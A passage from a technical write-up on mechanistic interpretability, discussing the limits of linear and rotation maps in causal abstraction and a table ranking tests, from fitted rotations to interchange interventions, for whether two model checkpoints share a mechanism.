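Another reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations, for which the theorem doesn't hold. However, these maps can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but notes that no one had yet found a causal variable encoded nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. The restriction may therefore exclude few variables in language models.

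*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable that the network doesn't have. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Combining a rotation with a more general linear map makes such errors more likely, but rotations alone fail to find meaningful representations in tasks that need the extra flexibility.

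Comparing checkpoints allows better safeguards than comparing a network with an algorithm. Researchers can fit the rotation between the checkpoints on ordinary text, as in the VR test above, without using any task data. They can also run the search for V on a checkpoint from before the model learned the task. If the search succeeds there too, it is probably too flexible to be informative.

### Ordering the tests

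The table runs from the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism to the strongest. Each row assumes held-out inputs and suitable controls.

| Test | What success establishes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A rotation fits closely | The high-variance directions correspond | Small but important directions, one layer's contribution, all later processing |
| An old probe works after mapping | B holds a readable signal in the expected direction | Whether B uses that signal |
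| A stitch fitted by direct matching works | B's later layers can use A's activations | The cues that each checkpoint relies on |
| Model Alignment Search works in both directions | Each checkpoint can use the part of the other's activations that affects behaviour | How the earlier layers compute it |
| Interchange interventions work at B in directions carried over from A | A particular variable has the same role at both checkpoints | How B computes that variable, and other variables |
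| Interchange interventions work for every variable in a proposed algorithm, and component effects match | Both checkpoints follow the same steps on the tested inputs | Finer details, and behaviour on other inputs |

Congruity is hard to place in this order because its strength depends on how well researchers know the circuit and how varied their samples are. Tensor similarity covers untested inputs, which no row of the table does, but for whole networks it establishes only that they compute the same function, not that they use the same mechanism.
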